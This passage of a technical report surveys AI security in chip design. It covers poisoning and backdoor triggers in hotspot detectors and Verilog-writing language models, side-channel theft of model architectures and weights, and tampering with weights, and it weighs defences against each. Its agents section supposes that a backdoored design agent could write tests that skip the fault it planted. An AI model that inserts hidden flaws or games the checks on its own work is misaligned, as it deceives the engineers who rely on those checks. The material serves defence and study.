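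Voting fails if the attacker has poisoned most teams' data, and Liu and colleagues tested only one malicious insider. Voting also requires a company to record where each training clip came from, and they don't claim that companies already do this.

Another defence removes the bias from the training data. The defender makes slightly altered copies of the training clips and labels them with the simulator. Printing is so sensitive to small changes that some copies of a harmless clip are hotspots. Copies of the poisoned clips still contain the trigger, so the training set now includes hotspots with the trigger, and the shortcut no longer reduces the training error. In tests on hotspot detectors, this cut the attack's success rate to about 0%. The defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or which clips contain it.

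This works because a simulator can label any layout the defender invents. The factory with the crack detector has no such tool, because no program can calculate whether the chip in an altered photograph would be cracked. An engineer could still remove the shortcut by photographing cracked and sound chips under the same conditions, but someone would first have to suspect which conditions mattered.

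### Models that write circuits

A language model that writes RTL code produces part of the circuit, whereas a hotspot detector can only pass or reject what a designer has drawn. A backdoor in the language model can therefore put a flaw directly into the design.

In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion weights that anyone can download, and trained it further on code in Verilog, a common language for RTL. Researchers get much of the Verilog for such training from public repositories, where attackers can also publish files. For each type of circuit under attack, Mankali and colleagues mixed four or five poisoned examples with 95 clean ones. Each poisoned example paired a request containing a trigger with a flawed circuit.

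A good trigger is rare enough that people seldom set it off by accident, but natural enough that nobody wonders about it. Mankali and colleagues counted words in a body of Verilog training code and found that "secure" and "robust" were among the rare ones. So an engineer who takes the trouble to ask for a secure memory may be the one who gets the sabotaged version. They also hid triggers in other places:

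| Where the trigger is | Trigger | Circuit | What the poisoned version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "arithmetic" | adder | adds correctly, but with a slower design |
| Comment in the code | "simple" and "secure" | priority encoder, which picks the most urgent request | gives a wrong result for one input pattern |
| Name of the module | "robust" | arbiter, which shares out access to a resource | always favours the same user for one combination of requests |
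| Name of a signal | "writefifo" | queue | fails to store one particular value |
| Code structure | "negedge", which makes a circuit act on the falling edge of the clock | memory | returns a fixed wrong value from one address |

Mankali and colleagues tested the models with VerilogEval, a standard set of design tasks with automatic checks, and measured how often each model's answers passed. In two of the cases, the poisoned model's pass rate was 0.97 and 0.95 times the clean model's. They conclude that VerilogEval couldn't detect the attack. The benchmark doesn't deliberately include rare words, so a backdoored model can complete every task without the trigger appearing. The result shows that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, but tests on the flawed circuits themselves might still find the flaws.

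Ordinary testing would probably find several of them. The sabotaged queue loses one of the 256 possible byte values. If an engineer writes 1,000 random bytes to it and reads them back, the chance of never using that value is (255/256)^1000, or about 2%. The arbiter has four request lines, so there are only 16 combinations to try. Mankali and colleagues accept that later testing may catch such flaws and that an attacker would need a payload triggered only by something much rarer. They didn't build one, and they describe selected cases without giving an overall success rate. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to insert a chosen flaw when prompted by a trigger, but weaker evidence that the flaw would reach a finished chip.

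Removing all comments from the training code also removes any triggers hidden in them, but it cut the model's pass rate by a factor of 1.62. That is a large loss for a defense that covers only one of the five places where triggers can be hidden.

### Removing the trigger from the request

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the success rates that RTL-Breaker lacks and propose a defence. They poisoned three open models, each with about seven billion weights, using training data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers were the meaningless token "cf", the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security" in the request. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned models added a hidden register that copies the circuit's input, which an attacker might later read through a side channel. The register doesn't affect the outputs, so the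 circuit passes every functional test. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time on the VerilogEval benchmark.

The defence assumes that attackers will put triggers in words that describe quality or style. Yang and colleagues expect this because words such as "8-bit" or "synchronous" determine what a circuit does, and changing them would make tests fail. A small separate model removes the quality and style words, so "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".

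Simply using the shortened request would lose some helpful context, so the model that writes the circuit processes both versions. For each possible next token it computes a score f from the full request and a score k from the shortened one, and combines them as

k + e^(−βD)·(f − k)

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. It is the square root of the average of (f − k)² over the whole vocabulary. The constant β, 1.5 by default, sets how strongly the defence responds to D. If D is 0.1, the model keeps about 86% of the difference that the extra words make. If D is 2, which suggests a trigger is present, it keeps 5%.

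On VerilogEval, the defence cut the average attack success rate to 2.16%. On a second benchmark, the rate was 1.39% in the paper's main comparison and 2.57% in its analysis of the default setting. Having another language model rephrase the request was much less effective, and about 24% of attacks on VerilogEval still succeeded. The word "security" was the hardest trigger to remove this way, because a rephrased request often still asks for something "secure" or "safe". The new defence didn't reduce the share of correct circuits on average, and it raised the share for one model by about nine percentage points, perhaps because the shortened requests were clearer.

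Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that making a trigger stronger cannot defeat the method. If a trigger raises the malicious tokens' scores by Δ, and D equals Δ, the remaining push is Δ·e^(−βΔ), which cannot exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default setting. But D is an average over the vocabulary, so the assumption that D equals Δ is doubtful. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a trigger that raises a single token's score by 10 gives a D of only 10/√32,000, or about 0.06, and the defence would leave 92% of the push. The proof covers triggers that shift scores across most of the vocabulary, and the measured success rates are better evidence for the method than the proof.

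The guess about attackers may also be wrong. The trigger in RTL-Breaker's memory example was "negedge", a functional requirement that a faithful summary of the request would keep. Yang and colleagues discuss triggers disguised as functional requirements, such as a request for a debug port, but didn't test them. When they discarded the whole description and gave the model only the circuit's name and connections, no attack succeeded, but the share of correct circuits fell from about 46% to 17%.

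The method needs the model's scores for every token, which a customer of a commercial service may not be able to see. For critical hardware, Yang and colleagues also recommend testing the generated circuit, formally verifying it and searching it for Trojans. The hidden register has no effect on any output, so a deterministic program that lists registers whose contents are never used should find it.

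### A poisoned Trojan detector

Neural networks trained to find hardware Trojans in chip designs can also be poisoned. In *PoisonedGNN*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors built on graph neural networks, which treat a circuit as a set of connected components and learn which arrangements look malicious. The trigger is a small piece of extra circuitry that leaves the design's function unchanged. After training on poisoned examples, a detector classified designs containing both a Trojan and the trigger as clean. The attack's success rate reached up to 100% on a public collection of Trojan-infected circuits. The same technique hid copied designs from a network meant to detect piracy.

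A poisoned detector is worse than a weak one. An engineer who knows that a tool misses one Trojan in ten can plan for it, but a poisoned tool performs well in every trial and then fails on the designs the attacker cares about. A chip company shouldn't count a detector as an independent check if it was trained on the same pool of data as the model whose output it inspects.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

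These experiments report poison as a percentage of the training data, which can overstate the difficulty of attacking a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionately more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. That number was enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

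The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies, so 250 should not be taken as universal. In the hotspot experiments, 0.05% poison (about 90 clips) had almost no effect. The network began to shift towards the wrong answer at 0.1% (roughly 180 clips) for one trigger and 0.3% (roughly 530) for the other, and the attack worked almost every time at 3% (about 5,300). Liu and colleagues trained only one network at each level, so these figures show only a trend. Yang and colleagues used about 12,000 training examples. In one of their models, 1% poison (some 120 examples) gave a success rate of 46%, and 10% gave 97%. Larger versions of that model were easier to backdoor at a fixed share of poison. The success rate rose from 79% at half a billion weights to 94% at 14 billion.

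The result has mixed implications for small chip datasets. A few hundred examples are a noticeable part of 12,000, and a company could have someone check every example, which is impossible for a large part of the public internet. But checking only helps if the poisoned examples look suspicious, and the poisoned layouts were all genuine. Small datasets may also depend more heavily on a few contributors than the internet does. One layout designer could easily supply 3% of a company's clips.

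The useful requirement is therefore a limit on the number of examples any one source can contribute before someone checks them independently. A rule that less than 1% of the data may come from unverified sources would be a poor one, because 1% of a large enough dataset contains enough examples for any of these attacks.

### Who can reach the data, and what happens after the model

To poison a model, an attacker needs access to its training set, which is not easy to get at many chip companies. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side*, compare four ways of supplying EDA models. They consider a model much less exposed to malicious attacks if a company trains it on its own designs for its own engineers. A model from an outside vendor is more exposed, and they expect this arrangement to become more common. In another, the vendor supplies an untrained method and each customer trains it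 on its own data, so the vendor's other customers have no access to the training set, but the customer's own insiders still do.

A closed training set therefore defends against strangers who publish poisoned code. It does little to stop the malicious layout designer, who works for the company. It also makes a vendor's training data harder for a buyer to inspect.

Closed data also makes it harder for vendors to get recent circuits, which they want because a model trained on old designs may do badly on new ones. Recent circuits are the ones companies most want to keep secret. Researchers have proposed letting several companies train a common model without sharing their designs, but Xie and colleagues warn that this brings many additional risks. A trained model can also leak its training data. Xie and colleagues describe an attack that starts from a random input and repeatedly adjusts it until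 the model's output matches its output for a secret design. In their experiments, matching the output alone didn't work, so they also had to use statistics stored in the network to guide the search. The attack also relies on the strong assumption that the attacker has the model's weights and a close estimate of its output for the secret design.

The stronger safeguard is sign-off, the final series of checks, run by mostly deterministic tools, that a design goes through before a company pays for masks. If these checks include a printing simulation of the whole layout, the simulator will find the hotspots that a backdoored detector missed, and the attack will do little more than waste time. But if the company simulates only the places that the detector flags, the hidden defects will pass sign-off.

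Designers are tempted to skip the full simulation because they adopted the network for its speed. Liu and colleagues needed about 0.9 seconds on one processor thread to create a poisoned clip and check it by simulation. Covering a chip of one square centimetre with their 195-nanometre squares would take about 2.6 billion clips, or roughly 75 years of computing at that speed. Commercial tools handle larger areas at once and run on many processors, so this greatly overstates how long sign-off takes, but it shows why designers want a quick filter. A company could simulate a random sample of the clips that the network passed. This would measure the network's ordinary miss rate well, but it would probably miss the hotspots of an attacker who needs to hide only a few.

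A hidden hotspot that gets through usually lowers the yield, so more chips are defective. Electrical tests will catch many of them, and most customers never receive the bad parts, but the company loses money and may take months to find the cause. A flaw that a language model writes into the RTL is more serious because it is in every copy of the chip and can stay dormant during testing.

The unreliability of language models gives some protection against backdoors in the circuits they write, because engineers have to check the output. Even without poisoned training data, the three models that Yang and colleagues used produced a correct circuit for only 35% to 42% of the VerilogEval tasks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so engineers may check their circuits less, even though a lower error rate is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

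### Models in the factory

All this evidence concerns chip design and comes from research datasets. Liu and colleagues used an open-source circuit and a freely available 45-nanometre process description because the commercial hotspot datasets lacked the settings they needed for simulation. None of these experiments attacked a model in a working factory, where networks inspect wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) and help to adjust the machines. There is little public evidence about poisoning in factories, and the hotspot results don't necessarily apply there.

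Some differences favour the factory and others favour the attacker. The crack detector's photographs come from the company's own cameras, so a stranger can't contribute any by publishing them on a website. But people have to label the photographs by eye, so an insider could mislabel a few dozen borderline cracks and defend the labels as honest judgements. Lighting, materials and machines also change over time, and a factory that retrains its detector every few months to keep up gives an insider a new opportunity each time.

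The factory can at least check a sample of labels by another method, for example by X-raying some of the chips marked "sound". Someone other than the labeller should choose the sample. Keeping old training sets and networks also helps, because the factory can go back to a version that predates a suspect contributor while it trains a replacement.

### Agents in chip design

EDA companies and researchers are moving from models that answer a single request to agents, in which a language model runs design tools and uses each result to decide what to do next. Mankali et al. and Yang et al. tested models that only write code on request, so the claims about agents below are inferences from their results.

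Language models write test programs as well as RTL, so a backdoored agent could interfere with the checks that catch a backdoored code writer. If the same poisoned model writes both the faulty queue and its test, it could learn to leave out of the test the one byte that reveals the fault. The test would be deterministic and run correctly, but it would miss the fault.

Agents can also add flawed circuits to the training data. If a company archives an agent's circuits and later trains a new model on that archive, the new model learns from the old one's flaws. An agent that looks up old designs while it works can copy a poisoned example without any retraining, much as prompt injection works through text that a model reads. In that case, deleting the file does help, at least for future requests.

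The mediator that Microsoft recommends for risky actions would fit here. This ordinary software would let the agent propose changes to the circuit but stop it from editing the reference design, the sign-off rules or the tests that decide whether its work passes. The archive should also label what an agent wrote, so that whoever trains the next model can leave it out.

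## Experiments: eavesdropping on a model as a chip runs it

An eavesdropper tries to copy a model, whereas poisoning changes it, usually before anyone uses it. The camera's encrypted storage stops a thief from reading the weights off the flash chip, but the processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. As the processor works, its power draw and radio emissions vary with the numbers it is handling.

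### From keys to weights

This kind of eavesdropping is older than AI. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, a 2024 paper, traces the use of electromagnetic emissions to eavesdrop back to the Second World War, and side-channel attacks on smartcards to the 1990s.

The classic attack recovers a cryptographic key from measurements of a chip's power draw. A smartcard that encrypts a message combines one byte of the message with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a published table. The attacker knows the message, and the key byte has only 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker works out which table entry the card would have read for each of several thousand messages and counts the 1s in that entry's binary form. A chip generally uses slightly more energy when it handles more 1s or flips more bits, so these counts predict the power draw. The predictions for the correct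 value rise and fall with the measurements.

Attackers measure the match with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. With N measurements, even a wrong guess produces correlations of about 1/√N by chance, so if the true correlation is only 0.01, the attacker needs well over 10,000 measurements. But the attacker can guess each of the 32 bytes in a 256-bit key separately, which takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

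A network also combines secret numbers with known ones, so the same method can work on weights. There are far more of them, though. A network with 5 million 16-bit weights holds 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, as much as 312,500 keys. Size isn't the only difference:

| | 256-bit key | 5 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| When the chip uses it | when it encrypts, decrypts or signs | in every inference, normally all of them |
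| Copies | can differ in every camera | usually the same in every camera of that model |
| Effect of a small error | the key is useless | the network may work almost as well |
| Value of a partial copy | the attacker may be able to guess the rest | depends on which part is missing |
| After a theft | the owner can often replace the key | the thief's copy keeps working |

The second row matters most to the camera's maker, because all the cameras use the same weights and a thief needs to extract them from only one.

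A model's architecture, which is separate from its weights, specifies how many layers the network has, what each layer does and how large it is. An attacker can't interpret signals from the weights without knowing which calculation the chip is doing, so learning the architecture is useful. It may otherwise tell a thief little, because many products use published architectures.

### Recovering the layers of a network

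In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered model architectures from Google's Edge TPU, an AI accelerator for small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, then moved an electromagnetic probe across the chip with a motorised table until they found the strongest signal.

The researchers considered 5,528 possible settings for each layer. Of these, 5,000 were for fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input, and 528 were for layers that slide a small grid over the picture. Testing every combination for MobileNet V1, a published image classifier with 28 layers, would mean 5,528²⁸ cases, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴.

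The attacker can't rely on a catalogue of each layer's signal, because the signal depends on how much data the layer receives, which in turn depends on all the layers before it. Even a catalogue of every possible pair of layers would need about 31 million entries.

Kurian and colleagues avoided this by identifying the layers one at a time, starting with the first. They ran their own networks on the board with every possible first layer and compared each signal with a recording of the unknown network. The best match identified the first layer and showed where it ended in the recording. They then fixed that layer and tried every possible second layer, continuing this way through the network. For 28 layers, this takes 28 × 5,528 = 154,784 cases. At roughly three hours per layer, the attack would take three and a half days. Like the attack on the key, it works because the attacker can check each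 piece separately.

On 18 published networks, the attack recovered an average of 99.91% of the layer settings. Its mistakes were small. In one network with 308 settings, its only error was to report 963 units in a layer that had 965.

The 99.91% doesn't include the weights, which the attack doesn't recover. It also doesn't fully cover how the layers connect. Some networks send the output of an early layer to a much later one, and Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They found a way to identify some of them, but it requires setting the victim's weights to zero, which an attacker would need another technique to do. The attacker also has to be able to open the device, feed it inputs and run other models on it. Running other models would be much harder on a camera that accepts only signed ones.

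### Listening through a wall

Opening a device may be easy for someone who has bought a camera, but it is hard for someone outside a company's server room. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a model's architecture from several metres away using an antenna and a software-defined radio that fit in a backpack.

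It works much like AM radio. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly give off radio waves. Each layer of a network reads and writes memory in its own pattern, and this activity makes the waves stronger or weaker:

received signal = carrier wave × memory activity

Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to recover a model's list of layers from the signal. Radio recordings are slow to collect, so they first trained it on logs of memory activity from 2,300 architectures and then on radio signals from another 260. They tested it on 260 architectures that were not in the training data, using five types of Nvidia consumer GPU.

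ModelSpy assigned the right type of layer to 97.6% of the moments in the signal and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The first figure overstates how accurate the copies were, because a long layer fills many more moments than a short one. When Xiao and colleagues compared the recovered lists of layers with the real ones, they needed an average of about 14 corrections per 100 layers.

The 97.6% is also an average over all five GPUs, not the result through a wall. On the one GPU in the wall tests, the figure was 97.1% with a clear line of sight and between 96.0% and 96.3% through wood, concrete or glass. Distance had a larger effect, with the figure falling to 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. ModelSpy averaged 70.5% when it had trained on a GPU from a different generation.

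An attacker can use the architecture to fool the network without learning its weights. The attacker trains a stand-in network of the same design, applies the fast gradient sign method to it, and hopes that the altered pictures fool the original too. In one test against a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, altered pictures succeeded 24% of the time when Xiao and colleagues used an ensemble of common architectures as the stand-in, and 59% of the time when they used ModelSpy's reconstruction. The attacker still needs suitable training data, which the radio signal doesn't supply. If the crack detector uses a well-known architecture, the attacker could also try the popular designs one by one instead of using the radio signal.

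### Recovering weights from a GPU

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, tried to extract a model's weights. They attacked two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which suit products such as cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, owns an identical board to practise on and knows which inputs the network receives. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the chips with an external fan, and measured the emissions with a fine probe and an oscilloscope that takes ten billion samples a second.

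A GPU can't add up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … in one step, so it keeps a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights knows everything here except wⱼ. Most trained weights lie between −5 and 5, a range that contains about 35,000 possible 16-bit values. For each value, the attacker calculates the new total for every recorded inference, predicts the chip's emissions from that total's bits, and checks how well the predictions match the recordings.

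On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and biases) from two layers of a published image classifier. This took up to 20 million recordings, collected over ten days, and about six minutes of computing per weight. They filled the network with random weights, so the experiment shows that parameters can be recovered from the signal, but not how well a stolen copy of a trained product would work.

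At that speed, recovering 5 million weights would take 57 years on one computer, but a thousand computers working in parallel could finish in three weeks. Horvath and colleagues don't expect the later layers to need more recordings. They considered a complete copy beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

On the Orin Nano, storing weights in fewer bits can both help and hurt the attacker. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and attacking the first layer took an average of just 300,000 recordings. But the chip multiplies four 8-bit weights by their inputs in one instruction and stores only the sum. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to guess all four weights together, from 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero avoids this, but a deep layer's inputs come from the network itself, so they are hard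 to control. The team recovered 316 parameters, all from the first layer.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access. That is reasonable advice for a data centre, but the camera's maker can't follow it once a customer has taken the camera home.

Four of the same researchers worked on a stronger attack, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. This time the GPU used its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the multiplication in large models. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and BarraCUDA had treated the emissions from all but one of these threads as noise. Kraken adds up the predicted emissions of every calculation in the group that uses the same weight.

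The attacker can also combine different moments in one recording. A network that slides a small grid of weights across a picture reuses each weight at every position, so the attacker can measure it many times during a single inference. In one example, combining three of these moments identified the correct weight after just over 10,000 recordings. BarraCUDA had already managed with an average of 300,000 recordings on the Orin Nano, although without Tensor Cores and at a lower clock speed. Horvath and colleagues instead contrast their method with the millions of recordings BarraCUDA needed, a figure that better fits the older board.

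Kraken also describes a test in which an antenna one metre away, behind glass, recorded signals from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights. The team assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the right value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Some information about the weights clearly reaches the antenna, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

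Having many weights protects a model less if most of them are public. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction. For a table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, the correction might be two tables of 2,000 by 8, so a thief would need 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Deeper layers are still hard to reach, but a malicious circuit planted in the chip could leak the weights without this guesswork.

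### Memory buses and PCIe

A processor can keep a 32-byte key in its own protected storage but often has no room there for 10 megabytes of weights, so it fetches them from a separate memory chip for every photograph. At 30 photographs a second, 300 megabytes a second travel over the memory bus, the wires between the two chips. A thief who taps those wires can read unencrypted weights directly, without statistical analysis.

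Encrypting the bus hides the values but not necessarily the addresses, amounts or timing of the reads. Suppose the thief knows that one layer outputs 256 numbers and sees the chip read 131,072 bytes of 8-bit weights for the next layer. If that layer is fully connected, it must have 131,072 / 256 = 512 units.

Servers have a similar problem with PCI Express (PCIe), the link between the main processor and the GPU. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes an attack that inferred features of a neural network from how much data the hardware moved, which addresses it used and how long each step took. The attack worked these out from emissions or PCIe activity. Kurian and colleagues list earlier attacks, including one that found which weights were zero by watching an accelerator's memory accesses. Another recovered an Intel accelerator's weights with a cold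 boot attack, which reads what is left in memory after someone cuts the power.

A chip can hide these patterns by moving data at the same rate for every layer. The more the layers differ in how much data they need, the more extra data the chip has to move. If three layers need 1, 2 and 8 megabytes and the chip reads 8 for each, it moves 24 megabytes instead of 11.

When a chip runs a language model, the users' text also needs protection. The model saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, Das, Khan and colleagues (2026) list these saved results among the assets to protect, and note that memory access patterns can reveal the tokens themselves. A chip designer who asks a language model to review unreleased RTL code therefore has to trust the hardware, as well as the model, with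 that code.

### Encrypted chatbot traffic

An eavesdropper may not need to be near the chip. Many chatbots send each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it. The connection is encrypted, but the usual encryption hardly changes the length of a message, so a longer word makes a larger packet. Someone on the user's wireless network or at the internet provider can see the size and timing of every packet.

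In 2025, Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack they called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing of encrypted conversations, which was enough to pick out conversations on some chosen subjects. The attack doesn't decrypt the text, but it may let a competitor learn that a chip company's engineers keep asking about a particular kind of flaw.

Ordinary websites also leak information through packet sizes, but the problem is worse for chatbots because they send their answers in tiny pieces, each reflecting a choice by the model. The provider can add random padding to each packet, which uses more bandwidth, or send several tokens together, which makes the user wait. At 50 tokens a second, sending tokens in groups of ten means the first words arrive about 0.2 seconds after the request instead of 0.02, not counting other delays.

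### Confidential computing

A company that runs its model on rented servers also has to consider the people who operate them, and confidential computing is meant to protect a program from those operators. The processor sets aside an area called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system can't read, and encrypts the area's data in memory. The company asks for an attestation report, as the factory's server did with the camera, and sends the weights only if the report shows the right hardware and software.

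A large model also needs a GPU, so the GPU must have a protected mode and its own attestation report, and the two chips must encrypt what they send each other. Das and colleagues point out that running a whole model inside a trusted environment takes considerable time and energy. Protecting only the sensitive part of the calculation and running the rest on an ordinary accelerator can reduce both, but this works only if the exposed part reveals little.

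Memory encryption gives limited protection if it provides only confidentiality. To save space and time, many processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone watching the bus can't read the value but can tell when it recurs at that address. An attacker who can also write to memory can record an encrypted block, wait until the processor has replaced it, and put the old one back. The old block decrypts correctly, so the processor uses out-of-date data.

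Integrity protection adds a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block increases memory use by 12.5%, or 1.25 megabytes for the 10-megabyte model. But an attacker can put back an old block and its old tag. To detect this, the processor needs a counter for each block and must protect the counters too.

The standard solution is a tree, in which each group of counters has a counter of its own, up to a single one inside the processor. With 16 gigabytes of memory and eight counters in each group, the tree has about ten levels, and one read from memory can require several more. These extra reads add substantial overhead on a server that handles hundreds of gigabytes.

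Weights are easier to protect than most data because they don't change during inference. The chip could use one version number for the whole model, include it in every tag, and store it inside the processor. It could then detect a replayed old block without needing a tree. A language model's saved text and intermediate results change constantly, so they would still need additional protection.

Several attacks in 2025 exploited these gaps with hardware that sits between a server's memory modules and its motherboard. Battering RAM replayed old encrypted data. WireTap and TEE.fail relied on repeated values in the encrypted traffic, WireTap on DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5. TEE.fail recovered the private keys that processors use to sign attestation reports.

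This is more serious than reading one customer's data, because a dishonest operator with such a key can sign a report claiming that an unprotected machine is protected. The customer finds the signature valid and sends over the weights. A genuine report from the GPU doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't prove that the processor next to it is keeping the data secret.

Processor makers generally exclude this kind of physical attack from their threat models. But a data centre's operator has physical access to the servers, and much of what confidential computing offers is protection from that operator. A company renting servers for a valuable model should therefore check the reports and also ask who can open the machines.

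### What the defences cost

Cryptographers have had three decades to develop defences against side channels, and several of them become expensive when the secret is a model.

The owner of a cryptographic key can change it before an attacker has collected enough measurements to recover it, but nobody can do this with a network's weights, because new ones would require training the network again. BarraCUDA needed an average of 300,000 inferences to recover a weight on the Orin Nano. A camera that inspects one chip a second runs that many in three and a half days.

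Masking splits a secret into pieces that each look random on their own. To calculate w·x, the chip picks a random number r and separately calculates (w − r)·x and r·x, which add up to w·x. This doubles the number of multiplications. If every weight gets a fresh 16-bit mask, the chip also has to generate 80 million random bits for each photograph. Encrypting a short block of data takes only a tiny fraction as many.

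The functions between layers are harder to mask. A common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a sum of 2 is split into 5 and −3, the correct output is 2, but applying ReLU to each piece gives 5 + 0 = 5. The chip needs a special procedure to get the right answer without putting the pieces together, and it must repeat that procedure for every unit in the layer. Masking also works best with whole numbers, because rounding in floating-point arithmetic may keep the pieces from adding up exactly.

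Shuffling means doing the multiplications in a random order. If a weight can appear at any of n moments, the correlation at one fixed moment falls to 1/n of what it was, and the attacker needs about n² times as many recordings. For a group of nine weights, 300,000 recordings become 24 million. An attacker who adds up all nine moments needs only about nine times as many recordings, or 2.7 million. Shuffling thousands of weights would protect them far better, but accelerators get much of their speed from reading memory in a fixed order.

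Chips can also mask their signals with noise. Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations, and Xiao and colleagues suggest running a dummy network alongside the real one. A dummy network of the same size doubles the arithmetic, and Xiao and colleagues warn that the slowdown could be costly for AI companies. A busy wireless router one metre from the computer reduced ModelSpy's accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%, but jamming those frequencies would disrupt the company's own Wi-Fi.

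None of these attack studies gives figures for the time, power or chip area that its suggested defences would need. For an accelerator with a small block of reprogrammable circuitry, Das and colleagues judge that encrypted, device-specific configuration of that block would add little overhead, that masking, shuffling and noise would add a moderate amount, and that a trusted execution environment would add the most. They did not measure these overheads. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to retrofit side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs.

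Metal shielding would stop the long-distance attack in Kraken cheaply and without changing the chip, but it wouldn't stop a thief who opens the case. For 16-bit networks, Horvath and colleagues suggest another defence that requires no extra multiplication. The chip starts the running total at the learned number b instead of adding b at the end, so the attacker has to guess b and the first weight together, which raises the number of possibilities from 2¹⁶ to 2³².

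The camera's maker could also limit how fast the network accepts pictures. BarraCUDA collected 20 million recordings in ten days, or about 23 a second. At one picture a second, collecting them would take more than seven months, and the limit wouldn't slow a factory that inspects one chip a second. The limit would have to be in hardware or signed firmware so that a thief couldn't remove it. It would do little against an attack that needs only 300,000 recordings.

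The security requirement also has to include the number of recordings. A common test for leaks makes two sets of recordings, one with a fixed weight and one with random weights, and compares them at every moment. The score, t, is the difference between the averages divided by its statistical uncertainty, and engineers treat a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of a leak. Because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, a chip that scores 1 after 30,000 recordings should score about 10 after 3 million. Engineers therefore can't test a requirement that the camera "shall not leak its weights" until someone decides how many recordings the attacker can make, and from how close.

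## Experiments: altered weights and altered chips

A thief who eavesdrops on the camera doesn't change its model, but other attackers alter the weights after training or the chip that runs them. Hardware engineers have dealt with tampering for decades, and signatures and memory checks protect ordinary programs against it. How well those defences suit a model depends partly on how much damage a single wrong bit can do.

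### One wrong bit

In firmware, a flipped bit may change an instruction or a constant. On the processors in most PCs, the codes for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit, so a single flip can make a program accept wrong passwords and reject the right one. The constant 40 in the camera's exposure rule is 00101000 in binary. Flipping the first bit turns it into 168, which makes the camera overexpose pictures that were already bright enough, while flipping the last bit turns it into 41, which hardly matters. Many other flips crash the program, which is at least easy to notice.

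A weight in 16-bit floating point has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F:

value = ±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and F is 0. Flipping the top bit of E adds 16 to it, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of F gives 0.5005.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping it multiplies most of them by 65,536, though a weight of 1 or more becomes infinity or an invalid number instead. In the simple detector with a million weights averaging 0.001, one such flip produces a weight of about 66. If the pixel it multiplies is half bright, the sum moves by 33 from its original value of only 2.3. The detector then classifies almost every chip as cracked, or almost every chip as sound, depending on the weight's sign.

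Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage a single bit flip can do. If the 256 levels run from −1 to 1, no flip can change a weight by more than about 1. For example, the level nearest to 0.5 is 0.498, and flipping its top bit turns it into −0.506. Quantized networks still carry some risk because they often keep a few scaling factors in floating point, and each of those multiplies many weights.

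Networks cope well with random errors. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers flipped bits in stored weights and found models quite resilient. But a random flip in a 16-bit weight has only a 1-in-16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, while an attacker can target that bit deliberately. Adversarial pictures differ from photographs with random noise in the same way.

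The camera's maker knows the largest weight in the trained network, so it could program the firmware to reject any weight above that. This check would catch a weight of 32,768, but not an attacker who makes small changes to many weights.

### After the signature check

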